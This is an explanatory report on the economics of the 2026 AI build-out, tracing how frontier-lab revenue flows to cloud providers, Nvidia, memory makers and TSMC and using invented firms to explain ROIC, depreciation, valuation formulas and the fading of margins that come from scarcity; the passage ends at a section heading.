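# Profit margins, company valuations and the return required on AI investment

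## The companies, the money flows and the terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) services such as chatbots and coding assistants run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, develop the most capable models and sell access to them. Cloud companies own data centres and rent out the computing capacity, or compute. The biggest spenders on data centres are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, which also use much of the capacity themselves. Neoclouds are newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that do little except rent out AI chips. Companies such as Nvidia design the processors, foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture them, and memory makers supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor.

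In 2026 some of these companies report very high profits, and investors have priced their shares expecting large profits to continue. Others are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres that have yet to pay for themselves. Some of that spending goes to the first group and contributes to its profits.

### Following a dollar down the chain

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that Anthropic, which charges firms to use its model, Claude, spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $9.86 billion of $16.96 billion. The second-quarter share was 48 cents, or $5.6 billion of $11.6 billion, based on figures from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

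Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute rented under short-term deals, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. This spending was revenue for the companies that rented out the capacity. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to this spending and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

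Those companies include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. They spend the money on electricity, staff, buildings and chips, but nobody publishes how Anthropic's payments are divided among these. As an illustration, if half of the 58 cents went towards Nvidia equipment, Nvidia would receive 29 cents. (Anthropic also uses chips that Google, Amazon and AMD designed.) In the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, the products it sold for $96.2 billion cost it $24.1 billion, or 25 cents per dollar of sales. So about 7 of the 29 cents would go to Nvidia's suppliers, and Nvidia would keep about 22 for research, overheads, tax and profit.

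The research group Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025 memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components, packaging (joining processor and memory into one unit) 15%, the processor itself 13%, and other parts the rest. On those proportions, more than 4 of the 7 cents would go to memory makers and about 2 to the manufacturing and packaging that TSMC dominates. This split of the 7 cents is rough, because Epoch AI's widest range for memory runs from 54% to 73%, its figures average over four chip designers, and Nvidia sells whole racks of equipment with many other parts in them. Nvidia also pays assemblers such as Foxconn, which it named among its manufacturing partners in November 2026.

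The trace also gets the timing wrong, because a cloud company buys chips before any user has paid for a service that runs on them, and recovers the money over years. Nvidia reported data centre sales of $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, while Anthropic's entire revenue in roughly the same months was $17.0 billion. Other labs and cloud customers pay as well, but the hyperscalers are buying chips largely with profits from their older businesses, and increasingly with money from lenders and shareholders.

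Some suppliers also invest in their customers. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Google and Amazon, which sell compute to Anthropic, bought about $10.0 billion and $5.0 billion of its shares under agreements signed in March and April 2026, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). When a supplier finances its customer, some of the supplier's revenue may be its own money returning, so the sale is weaker evidence of demand from users. Kress acknowledged that some would call this circular financing, but said Nvidia's risk is limited because it could redeploy the chips to other customers. That is a fair reply while buyers are queuing for chips, as they were in 2026, but it would be much weaker in a slump that hit all of them together.

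Some contracts along the chain are firmer than others. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the coming decade whether or not it uses the capacity, while its own customers can leave at any time. By late 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026). If users cut back, the lab's profit shrinks first. The cloud companies lose revenue if the lab cannot pay or does not renew, and the chip designer loses revenue if the cloud companies stop ordering.

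### The accounting terms, with an invented company

Harbour Compute is an imaginary business that rents servers to AI labs. At the start of its first year it buys $100 million of servers. This is capital expenditure, or capex, which means money spent on long-lived assets. Harbour expects the servers to last five years, so it spreads the cost evenly and charges $20 million a year against its revenue. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

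Labs pay Harbour $50 million in the first year. Electricity, repairs and data centre staff cost $10 million and depreciation is $20 million, so the direct cost of the service is $30 million. That leaves $20 million, or 40% of revenue, which is Harbour's gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs).

Gross margin depends on which costs a company counts as direct, and this choice matters a great deal for a frontier lab. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Gross margin excludes research spending, so a lab can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

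Harbour spends another $5 million on sales and administration, which leaves an operating profit of $15 million. Tax at 20% takes $3 million. The remaining $12 million is its after-tax operating profit, before any interest on debt. Leaving interest out makes it possible to compare a company that borrows with one that does not.

Invested capital is the money tied up in the business, mainly in equipment, buildings and working capital (inventory and unpaid customer bills, less what the company owes its own suppliers). Harbour has only its servers, so its invested capital at the start of the year is $100 million. Return on invested capital (ROIC) is after-tax operating profit divided by invested capital. Harbour's ROIC is 12%.

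Whether 12% is a good return depends on the cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require for a business of this risk. If Harbour's lenders and shareholders could earn 9% on something equally risky, Harbour creates value for them only when it earns more than 9%. At 12%, it earns $3 million a year more than they require. At 7%, it would still report a profit, but its owners would have done better to invest elsewhere.

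Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. Depreciation reduces profit but uses no cash, because Harbour paid for the servers when it bought them. The first year's operations therefore bring in $32 million, which is the $12 million profit plus the $20 million of depreciation. Subtracting the $100 million spent on servers leaves free cash flow of minus $68 million. In each of the next four years, if Harbour buys nothing more, free cash flow is $32 million. Over the five years, free cash flow and reported profit both total $60 million, but the profit is spread evenly while the cash flow is negative in the first year and positive afterwards.

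A profitable company in the middle of a building programme can therefore have sharply negative free cash flow without anything being wrong. Its ROIC can also rise as its assets depreciate, even if profit stays the same. By the second year Harbour has written its servers down to $80 million, so the same $12 million profit gives a ROIC of 15%. Both the profit and the ROIC assume that the servers last five years. If they are worthless after three, Harbour has been understating its costs from the start.

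The supplier counts the full $100 million as revenue when it delivers the servers, while Harbour expenses the same sum over five years. During a boom, profits across the chain therefore rise ahead of costs, because suppliers have already reported the gain on equipment that buyers have barely begun to depreciate. If purchases level off, the suppliers' growth stops while the buyers' depreciation keeps rising for some years.

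### Two questions

Investors in Nvidia or Anthropic pay today for profits expected over many years, so the price is justified only if those profits last long enough. High returns attract competitors, and a company's ROIC usually drifts back towards its cost of capital over a time called the fade period. A supplier can be very profitable now and still be overpriced if investors have assumed too long a fade period.

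Someone who finances data centres has already spent the money and needs to know how much the buildings and chips must bring in, after running costs, to repay the investment and cover the cost of capital.

The two questions can have opposite answers. If builders add too much capacity and rents collapse, Nvidia has still been paid for every chip it delivered, though it will lose future orders. If users spend heavily on AI but rival chips force Nvidia to cut its prices, the data centres may earn a good return while Nvidia's shareholders are disappointed. Frontier labs matter to both questions because their own shares depend on lasting profits and their payments for compute supply much of the revenue the builders are counting on.

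The price of a chip affects the two answers differently. Suppose the supplier makes Harbour's servers for $25 million and raises their price from $100 million to $125 million, and nothing else changes.

| $ million, first year | Servers cost 100 | Servers cost 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour's revenue | 50 | 50 |
| Electricity, repairs, data centre staff | 10 | 10 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 25 |
| Harbour's gross margin | 40% | 30% |
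| After-tax operating profit | 12 | 8 |
| Invested capital | 100 | 125 |
| Harbour's ROIC | 12% | 6.4% |
| Supplier's gross profit on the sale | 75 | 100 |
| Supplier's gross margin | 75% | 80% |

The supplier's gross profit rises by a third and Harbour's profit falls by a third. Harbour's ROIC drops by nearly half, because the higher price raises both its depreciation and the capital on which it must earn a return. To get back to a 9% ROIC, Harbour would need revenue of about $54 million, 8% more than before. That money would have to come from the labs and ultimately from their users. A forecast that suppliers will keep their margins and builders will earn good returns is therefore also a forecast about how much users will pay.

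A more expensive chip need not hurt a data centre builder if it does more work. Kress told analysts that Nvidia's potential revenue from each gigawatt of data centre power capacity had risen from about $18 billion to $25 billion and then $40 billion over three generations of chips, and that the newest, Vera Rubin, produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as its predecessor. A builder that cannot get more electricity could pay $40 billion instead of $25 billion and come out well ahead if it can sell the extra output at a decent price. Selling it at that price may be difficult, because its competitors are buying the same chips and will have the same extra output to sell.

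Memory prices in 2026 are an example of this mechanism. Kress said that costs had risen more than Nvidia expected and that its gross margin would fall from 75% to a low of 71–72%, then recover to 72–73% as price increases took effect. Customers had been notified of price increases above 15% on some AI servers, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. Microsoft's $190 billion capex outlook included about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. That $25 billion, 13% of the total, buys no additional computing. The higher prices benefited memory makers and left the builders with more capital on which to earn a return.

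### The scale in December 2026, and the evidence

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). TrendForce, a market research firm, counts nine companies, four of them Chinese, and puts their combined capex at $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, were about $895 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

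Company accounts are the strongest evidence of what companies have earned and spent, but they rest on judgements such as the useful life of a chip, and the quarterly ones, including Anthropic's, are unaudited. They also give an incomplete picture of dealings between companies. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same loan notes differed by $15.7 billion.

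Contracts and order books give some indication of the future, though the headline totals mix firm commitments with optional ones. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, allow either side to cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. Even a firm minimum payment depends on the ability of the company that owes it to pay. Management forecasts deserve even more caution, because managers know the order book better than any outsider and also have an interest in supporting the share price.

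When companies don't disclose figures, outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI modelled the production cost of one Nvidia chip, the B200, from ranges for the price of memory, the proportion of usable chips per wafer and other inputs. The model is useful for seeing which inputs matter, but it leaves out research and software costs. Epoch AI also warns that the implied margin is probably higher than Nvidia's actual margin, because Nvidia mostly sells assembled systems. Models of a data centre or of the whole build-out similarly estimate the revenue that would be needed under stated assumptions, so their reliability depends on those assumptions.

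An analyst can work back from a share price to the profits investors must be assuming, then judge whether those profits are plausible. The price does not prove that investors are right, and several of these shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Earlier booms, such as those in railways and telecoms, can show how often high profits lasted and who bore the losses, but there have been few of them, and none involved equipment that aged as fast as AI chips.

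## How margins translate into company value

An investor cannot value Nvidia from its gross margin of about 75% alone, because gross margin leaves out research spending, overheads and the money a company must tie up to earn its revenue.

### From gross margin to return on capital

ROIC corrects both omissions. It equals the after-tax operating margin (after-tax operating profit divided by revenue) multiplied by revenue per dollar of invested capital. Harbour Compute, the imaginary server business, kept 24 cents of each dollar of revenue as after-tax operating profit and earned 50 cents of revenue per dollar of invested capital, so its ROIC was 24% × 0.5, or 12%.

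Two more invented companies show how much the second number matters. Alder designs chips and pays a foundry to make them, so its capital is mostly inventory and unpaid customer bills. Birch makes chips in its own factories. Both spend $20 million on research and overheads and pay tax at 20%.

| $ million | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Gross profit | 60 | 60 |
| After-tax operating profit | 32 | 32 |
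| Invested capital | 40 | 200 |
| Revenue per dollar of capital | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| ROIC | 80% | 16% |
| Extra capital needed to grow 10% | 4 | 20 |
| Free cash flow in that year | 28 | 12 |

Both companies have a gross margin of 60%, but in a year of 10% growth Alder has more than twice as much cash left for its owners as Birch. Birch could not catch up by raising its margin. Even if its chips cost nothing to make and it had no overheads, it would earn $80 million after tax on $200 million of capital, a ROIC of 40%.

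### The value formula

In the early 1960s, investors disagreed about whether a share was worth its future earnings or its future dividends. Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani, economists who later won Nobel prizes, showed in *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares* (1961) that the two answers are the same once you subtract from earnings the investment needed to produce them (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood*, 2015). *Valuation* (Koller, Goedhart and Wessels, 2025), the standard textbook by consultants at McKinsey, traces its approach to that paper.

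The textbook's central formula takes three steps, which University of London's *Introduction to Valuation* (2023) sets out in full. Profit grows at a rate equal to the share of profit reinvested multiplied by the ROIC on that investment. A company that reinvests half its profit at 10% grows 5% a year. So the share it must reinvest is growth divided by ROIC, and the rest is free cash flow:

free cash flow = profit × (1 − growth ÷ ROIC)

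Next, someone who buys a steadily growing stream of cash earns the first year's cash as a percentage of the price, plus the growth rate. At a fair price that total equals the cost of capital, which gives:

value = free cash flow ÷ (cost of capital − growth)

Putting the two together:

value = profit × (1 − growth ÷ ROIC) ÷ (cost of capital − growth)

Profit here is next year's after-tax operating profit. The formula works only if growth is below the cost of capital, and it holds every rate constant for ever. With profit of 100 and a cost of capital of 10%, it gives these values:

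| ROIC | No growth | 4% growth | 6% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,125 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 1,111 | 1,250 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 833 | 625 |

At 4% growth, the company with a 40% ROIC reinvests a tenth of its profit and has 90 left, which is worth 90 ÷ 0.06 = 1,500. The company with an 8% ROIC must reinvest half its profit to grow at the same rate, so it has 50 left, which is worth 833. The faster this second company grows, the less it is worth, because each dollar it invests brings in 8 cents a year when investors require 10, so the dollar becomes an asset worth 80 cents.

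This is also why an earnings multiple is a poor guide on its own. The University of London course compares two companies that each earn 100 and grow 5% a year, again with a 10% cost of capital. One reinvests half its profit and is worth 10 times earnings, while the other reinvests a quarter and is worth 15 times.

Starting from a company's capital gives the same value. According to *Discounted Economic Profit Equals Discounted Free Cash Flow*, an appendix in the McKinsey textbook, a company is worth its invested capital plus the present value of whatever it earns above the cost of that capital. (Present value is what a future sum is worth today, discounted at the cost of capital.) With a ROIC of 40%, profit of 100 requires 250 of capital. Investors require 25 a year on that, so the surplus is 75, and a surplus of 75 growing at 4% is worth 1,250. Adding the 250 gives 1,500 again. With a ROIC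 of 8%, the same profit requires 1,250 of capital and falls 25 a year short of what investors require. The company is then worth only 833, although it reports a profit every year. A data centre builder could end up in this position.

### How long the profits last

No company keeps a 40% ROIC for ever, so the question is how much of the value survives if the return falls. Miller and Modigliani included a time limit in their 1961 work, and Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Competitive Advantage Period*, a report from the investment manager Morgan Stanley, simplify their formula to:

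value = profit ÷ cost of capital + investment × (ROIC − cost of capital) × T ÷ (cost of capital × (1 + cost of capital))

T is the number of years in which new investment earns more than the cost of capital. The first term is the value of today's profit if it stays flat. The second is the value of growth. *Estimates of the Cost of Capital Relevant for Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Miller and Modigliani, 1967) describes this value as the product of how profitable the investment opportunities are, how large they are and how long they last.

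Suppose a company earning 100 can invest a quarter of its profit each year at 40%, and its cost of capital is 10%. Flat profits are worth 1,000, and each year of such opportunities adds about 68. Five years of them make the company worth 1,341 and twenty years make it worth 2,364. (The simplified formula is exact in this case because profit grows at 10%, the same as the cost of capital. Otherwise it is an approximation.)

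In the formula, new investment earns only an ordinary return after T runs out, but old investments go on earning 40%. This generous assumption may be reasonable for a business with long contracts or a patent on each product. It is much less reasonable for a company that sells a new generation of chips every year or two, because a price cut affects everything it sells from then on.

A harsher test is to let the existing profit fall. A profit of 100 a year, with no growth and no new investment, is worth 1,000 if it never falls, again discounted at 10%. If it halves after three years, the first three payments are worth 249 today. The 50 a year after that is worth 500 at the end of year three, or 376 today, so the total is about 624. If it halves after ten years, the total is about 807. An investor who pays 807 expecting the profit to halve after ten years loses 23% of the investment, in present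 value, if it halves after three.

Profits may also decline gradually. In Mauboussin and Callahan's model, the gap between a company's ROIC and the average shrinks by a fixed proportion each year, called the fade rate. At a fade rate of 20%, close to the average they found across American industries, a company whose ROIC starts at 40% when the average is 10% would have an ROIC of about 20% after five years and 13% after ten. The gap never quite closes, so measuring a fade period this way requires a cut-off, such as the year when ROIC comes within two or three points of the cost of capital.

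When surplus profit fades gradually, a high-return company loses far more of its value than an ordinary one. Without growth, a company is worth its invested capital plus the value of its surplus profit, which is the surplus divided by the sum of the cost of capital and the fade rate. At a 10% cost of capital, a company that earns 100 on capital of 250 has a surplus of 75. If the surplus fades at 20% a year, it is worth 75 ÷ 0.30, or 250, so the company is worth 500. A company that earns 100 on capital of 833 has a surplus of 17 and is worth 889. Both would be worth 1,000 if their profits never faded. A chip designer's high ROIC makes it valuable while its advantage lasts, but little invested capital supports its share price when the advantage ends.

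### Lasting advantages and temporary shortages

Some companies have earned high returns for decades, although many economists once expected competition to remove such returns quickly. The reasons usually fall into a few categories.

Scale can protect a company's margins from competition. If designing a chip costs $1 billion, a company that sells ten million of them spends $100 a chip on design, and a rival that sells one million spends $1,000. The larger company can charge a price that gives it a good return and its rival a loss. Switching costs also protect margins, since a customer whose engineers have written years of software for one make of chip must rewrite it or accept slower programs to switch to another. Accumulated research has a similar effect because a rival has to repeat it before it can compete, while the leader continues its own research. Mauboussin and Callahan cite work by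 the economist James Bessen, who argues that complex proprietary software now spreads between companies more slowly than earlier technologies did. They also cite research that attributes a decline in new entrants since about 2000 to regulation favouring existing companies.

Other forces shorten the period. An entrant with a cheaper product and a different business model can turn a strong position into a weak one in a few years. Large buyers can push for lower prices or make the product themselves, as Google and Amazon do with some of their AI chips. Mauboussin and Johnson (1997), in *Competitive Advantage Period "CAP"*, also point to the pace of change in the industry. They expected investors to pay less for high returns in technology than for equally high returns in a business such as soft drinks, because a technology leader must keep winning as the industry changes.

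A shortage can also produce high margins, and a company's accounts will not show whether its margins come from a shortage or an advantage. Suppose a buyer can earn 100 from the leading chip and 70 from the best rival, whose maker must charge 30 to cover its costs and its cost of capital. When both chips are plentiful, the rival sells for 30 and leaves the buyer 40 better off. The leading chip's maker can then charge at most 60, because at any higher price the buyer would gain more from the rival. When the rival has sold out, the leading chip's maker can charge almost 100.

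If the leader charges 90 during the shortage and its chip costs 25 to make, its gross margin is 72%. When supply catches up and the price falls to 60, the margin falls to 58%. Gross profit per chip drops by almost half, from 65 to 35, so the company must sell nearly twice as many chips to earn the same gross profit. The remaining 35 comes from having a better product and may last as long as the product stays better, while the other 30 is a scarcity profit that lasts until someone builds enough capacity.

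Scarcity profits add to a company's value because a shortage of factories can take years to end, but it is a mistake to value them as permanent. On the earlier figures, a profit that halves after three years is worth about a quarter more than one that has already halved.

High margins can come from a shortage or from a lasting advantage. In a shortage, weaker suppliers raise their prices too, delivery times lengthen and customers accept products they would normally reject. A supplier with a lasting advantage can charge more than its rivals even when they have chips to spare. Several suppliers sell similar memory chips, so the memory price increases of 2026 look more like a result of scarcity than Nvidia's margin does, though Nvidia's margin probably reflects both scarcity and a lasting advantage.

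Accounting can also inflate reported profits. Koller and colleagues say that banks' profits in the two years before the 2007–2009 financial crisis were overstated because the banks had not set aside enough for bad loans. A company that overestimates how long its servers will last makes the same kind of error.

### What an AI service can pay for a chip

Even a supplier with no rivals cannot charge more than its customers can recover. Bakers want ovens only because people want bread. Marshall called this derived demand in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890. The most a producer will offer for one input is the price it can get for the finished product, less the cost of all the other inputs.

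A fall in what users pay becomes larger, in percentage terms, at each step up the chain. With revenue of $50 million a year, and the same other costs, tax rate and five-year server life as before, Harbour can pay at most $112 million for its servers and still earn a 9% ROIC in the first year. (Discounting each year's cash flow would give about $129 million, because the capital at stake shrinks as the servers age.) If the labs cut their payments by a fifth, to $40 million, that maximum falls by 29%, to $80 million, because Harbour's other costs stay the same. The servers still cost the supplier $25 million to make, so its highest possible gross profit falls by 37%, from $87 million to $55 million.

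The same arithmetic works in the other direction when users spend more, which is one reason chip suppliers have done so well in the boom.

Marshall also used the example of a plasterers' strike to set out four conditions under which a shortage of one input would sharply raise its price. The input must be essential, with no good substitute at a moderate price. Customers must be willing to pay much more for the finished product rather than go without. The input must be a small part of the total cost, so that even a 50% rise in its price barely affects the price of a house. And the suppliers of the other inputs must be willing to accept lower prices when output falls, which leaves more money for the scarce input.

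Memory meets the third condition better than the complete AI server does. In the illustrative breakdown of Anthropic's revenue, Nvidia received 29 cents of each dollar, of which about 4 cents went to memory makers. Doubling the price of memory would cost the lab about 4 cents more per dollar of revenue if everyone passed the increase on, while doubling the price of Nvidia's equipment would cost it 29 cents more. The fourth condition may hold too. A data centre owner with a finished building and a power connection earns nothing until it installs chips, so it may accept a poor return on the building to get them.

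Substitution is the main limit on a supplier's pricing power. Marshall pointed out that builders could use less plaster or find someone else to do the work. An AI company can use smaller models, switch to a different make of chip or limit how much computing each customer gets. These options take time to develop, so a supplier has more pricing power in the first year of a shortage than in the fourth.

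Hyperscalers can use money from their older businesses to spend more on chips than AI services currently earn, for as long as they expect those services to grow. Derived demand therefore does not limit chip prices every year. Chip sales depend on forecasts of what users will pay as well as on what they pay now. If the forecasts turn out to be too high, chip orders could fall even while user spending is still rising.

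### Working back from a share price

An ordinary discounted cash flow valuation estimates a company's value from a forecast. In *Expectations Investing*, Rappaport and Mauboussin (2001) proposed starting with the share price instead and solving for the forecast that would justify it. Judging whether that forecast is believable is often easier than producing a better one. The steps below combine the versions of this method in Mauboussin and Johnson and in Mauboussin and Callahan.

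1. Multiply the share price by the number of shares and add net debt (borrowings less cash). This is what investors are paying for the operating business.
2. Estimate the cost of capital.
3. Forecast revenue growth, after-tax operating margin and investment. Use analysts' consensus figures, because the purpose is to find out what investors in general expect. Check that the ROIC these figures imply on new investment is plausible.
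4. Decide what happens when the advantage ends. Mauboussin and Johnson keep profit flat from then on and divide it by the cost of capital.
5. Extend the forecast one year at a time until its present value equals the amount in step 1. The number of years is how long investors expect the company to go on finding investments that earn more than the cost of capital.
6. Judge that number against similar companies, the reasons the advantage might last, and the amount customers would have to spend. Mauboussin and Callahan expect most companies to come out between 5 and 20 years.

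For example, suppose investors value a company at 2,500. It will earn 100 next year, analysts expect profit to grow 20% a year, new investment earns 40% and the cost of capital is 10%. The company must reinvest half its profit to grow that fast. It is worth 1,000 today if growth stops immediately, 1,817 if growth lasts five years and about 2,500 if it lasts eight. After eight years of growth, profit is about 430. If the company keeps 50 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, its customers must by then be spending about 860 a year, up from 200. The analyst can compare that spending with what the customers are likely to earn from the product.

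The same share price can fit several combinations of growth rate, years of growth and required return. If investors require a 12% return instead of 10%, the same price implies eleven years of growth. Mauboussin and Johnson showed this with the cereal maker Kellogg, whose shares cost about $70 in 1997. That price was consistent with 10% annual cash flow growth for 15 years, faster growth for 10 years or slower growth for 20. An analyst should therefore report a range of combinations.

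The method is also circular, as Mauboussin and Johnson acknowledge. If the share price rises and the forecasts stay the same, the implied period lengthens. They estimated that Intel's went from about five years to nine during 1996, when its shares rose about 135%. The shares doubled between May, when Intel announced it would skip its usual autumn price cut, and the end of the year. They attributed 65% of the year's gain to the longer period. But the period is calculated to account for whatever part of the share price the forecasts don't explain, so the calculation cannot show whether the increase reflected sound judgement about Intel's strength or simple enthusiasm.

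For companies with very high margins, step 4 deserves the most scrutiny. Flat profits after year eight mean that the company keeps earning 430 a year forever on the capital it already has, which is a less cautious assumption than it sounds. If profit instead halves when growth stops, as it might when a shortage ends, the company in the example is worth about 1,500. To justify a value of 2,500 despite that drop, 20% growth would have to last nearly thirteen years.

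## The accounts of chip designers and foundries

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia kept 74.8% of its $115.8 billion revenue as gross profit. Three other companies matter most in AI chips. Broadcom helps Google and other large buyers design chips of their own (custom chips), AMD sells the main alternative to Nvidia's processors, and TSMC manufactures for all of them. Their annual accounts give these gross margins:

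| Gross margin, % | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 56.9 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| Broadcom | 66.5 | 68.9 | 63.0 | 67.8 |
| AMD | 45 | 46 | 49 | 50 |
| TSMC | 59.6 | 54.4 | 56.1 | 59.9 |

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its 2025 figure covers the twelve months to January 2026. Broadcom's year ends around the start of November.

Some of these figures are not directly comparable. Nvidia's 56.9% for 2022 includes about $2 billion of charges for stock it could not sell when demand for gaming cards collapsed. Its 2025 figure includes a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip it had designed for China before the US government restricted exports. That charge reduced the margin in the quarter to April 2025 from 71.3% to 61.0%, according to Nvidia's filing. Broadcom bought the software company VMware in late 2023, and the yearly charge for the technology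 it acquired reduced its 2024 margin by more than ten percentage points. Software also made up about 42% of Broadcom's 2025 revenue, so its overall margin is a poor guide to what it earns on AI chips. AMD's margin combines data centre processors with chips for PCs and games consoles.

Nvidia's margin has been steady since AI came to dominate its business. Morningstar's *Nvidia earnings predictably outstanding results; strong forward guidance* reports an adjusted margin of 75% on revenue of $18.1 billion in the quarter to October 2023. The margin was 74.6% a year later and 73.4% the year after that, according to NVIDIA (2025). Over the three years to October 2026, revenue grew more than sixfold, and the margin was the same at the end as at the start.

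### Return on capital at Nvidia and TSMC

Nvidia's operating profit in the October quarter was $77.5 billion. The company expects a tax rate of 16–18%, which leaves about $64 billion after tax, or $257 billion at an annual rate. According to its July commentary, Nvidia entered the quarter with $63.1 billion of unpaid customer bills and $31.6 billion of inventory. If its buildings, equipment, prepayments and goodwill (the premium it paid for companies it bought) came to another $60 billion, and we ignore what it owed its suppliers, invested capital was about $155 billion and ROIC was 166%. Both assumptions probably overstate the capital. Adding the nearly $50 billion that Nvidia has put into frontier labs to invested capital, as a cost of winning their business, would still leave ROIC at about 125%.

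TSMC started 2025 with NT$4.32 trillion of shareholders' equity and about NT$1.02 trillion of borrowings. Subtracting NT$2.42 trillion of cash and securities from the total leaves NT$2.92 trillion of invested capital.

| | Nvidia, October 2026 quarter × 4 | TSMC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $463 billion | NT$3,809 billion |
| Operating profit | $310 billion | NT$1,936 billion |
| Tax rate used | 17% | 16% |
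| After-tax operating profit | $257 billion | NT$1,626 billion |
| Invested capital at the start | $155 billion (estimate) | NT$2,920 billion |
| Revenue per unit of capital | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| ROIC | about 166% | about 56% |

TSMC's ROIC depends heavily on how much of its cash counts as invested capital. A foundry that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on factories arguably needs a large reserve, and counting all of TSMC's cash would reduce its ROIC to about 30%. Even so, both companies earn returns several times any plausible cost of capital.

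By the growth formula in the previous section, Nvidia would have to reinvest about 18% of its profit to grow 30% in a year, and TSMC about 54%. In 2025 TSMC's capex was $40.9 billion, a third of its revenue. Nvidia spent much less, $4.4 billion or 2.5% of revenue in the six months to July 2026, because its suppliers own the factories. Like Alder, the invented designer in the previous section, Nvidia therefore has much more cash left for its owners.

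If returns fade, the foundry can be worth more than the designer. Take two companies that each earn 100 after tax and do not grow, one with Nvidia's ROIC and the other with TSMC's. At a 10% cost of capital and a fade rate of 20%, the designer is worth about 373 and the foundry about 453, because the foundry has three times as much capital behind the same profit. This assumes that the factories always earn at least an ordinary return, but they may not in a slump, because a foundry still has to record depreciation on half-empty factories. In 2023, TSMC's revenue fell by 4.5% and its gross margin fell by more than five points, partly because of the start-up costs of a new manufacturing process.

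A chip designer is normally safer than a foundry in a downturn because it can order fewer chips. Nvidia has given up much of that protection by promising to buy supplies, mostly memory, years ahead.

### Memory prices and the expected fall in margin

Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% on revenue of about $130 billion in the 14-week quarter ending in January 2027, according to the outlook reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). The company attributes the lower margin to memory prices. In November 2025, Kress was working to "hold gross margins in the mid-seventies", according to a summary of that month's call reposted by Climateer Invest (2025). In August 2026 she described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected prices to rise further in 2027. The October quarter's margin beat the 74% she had forecast. On the November 2026 call,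 however, Kress, who also became interim chief executive that month, repeated her forecast that the margin would reach its low in the January quarter and recover to 72–73% in fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028.

Memory may be only part of the explanation. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that Nvidia's full racks combine processors, memory, networking and other parts with different cost structures. As the company sells more complete racks, its average margin could gradually fall even if it keeps the same pricing power on each part.

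A lower gross margin does not always mean less profit. To use invented costs, a system that costs Nvidia $25 sells for $100 at a 75% margin. If the cost rises to $30 and Nvidia raises the price by $5, it still makes $75 on the system, but its margin falls to 71.4%. Nvidia is probably worse off than this in the current quarter, because its price increases take effect only in the next one. After that, a 72.5% margin on a $30 cost would mean a price of $109 and a gross profit of $79, so customers would be paying for all the extra memory and about $4 more.

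Memory makers gain from Nvidia's growth whether or not its margin falls. Nvidia's guidance implies revenue of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027, and the company forecasts 75% growth for fiscal 2028, up from the 70% it forecast in August, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). That growth would bring revenue to about $740 billion. If its margin were 72.5% instead of 75%, Nvidia would spend an additional $18.5 billion a year on direct costs, beyond the increase from higher volume, and most of that $18.5 billion would go to memory makers. Nvidia's margin would still be very high, so memory makers have so far taken a modest part of its profit. Their own profits have changed much more. SK hynix, the Korean memory maker, had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023 and an operating profit of 47.2 trillion won, almost half its revenue, in 2025.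 A recovery that fast is typical of an industry in which prices depend on scarcity, and prices can fall just as fast.

### What the supply commitments would cost in a slump

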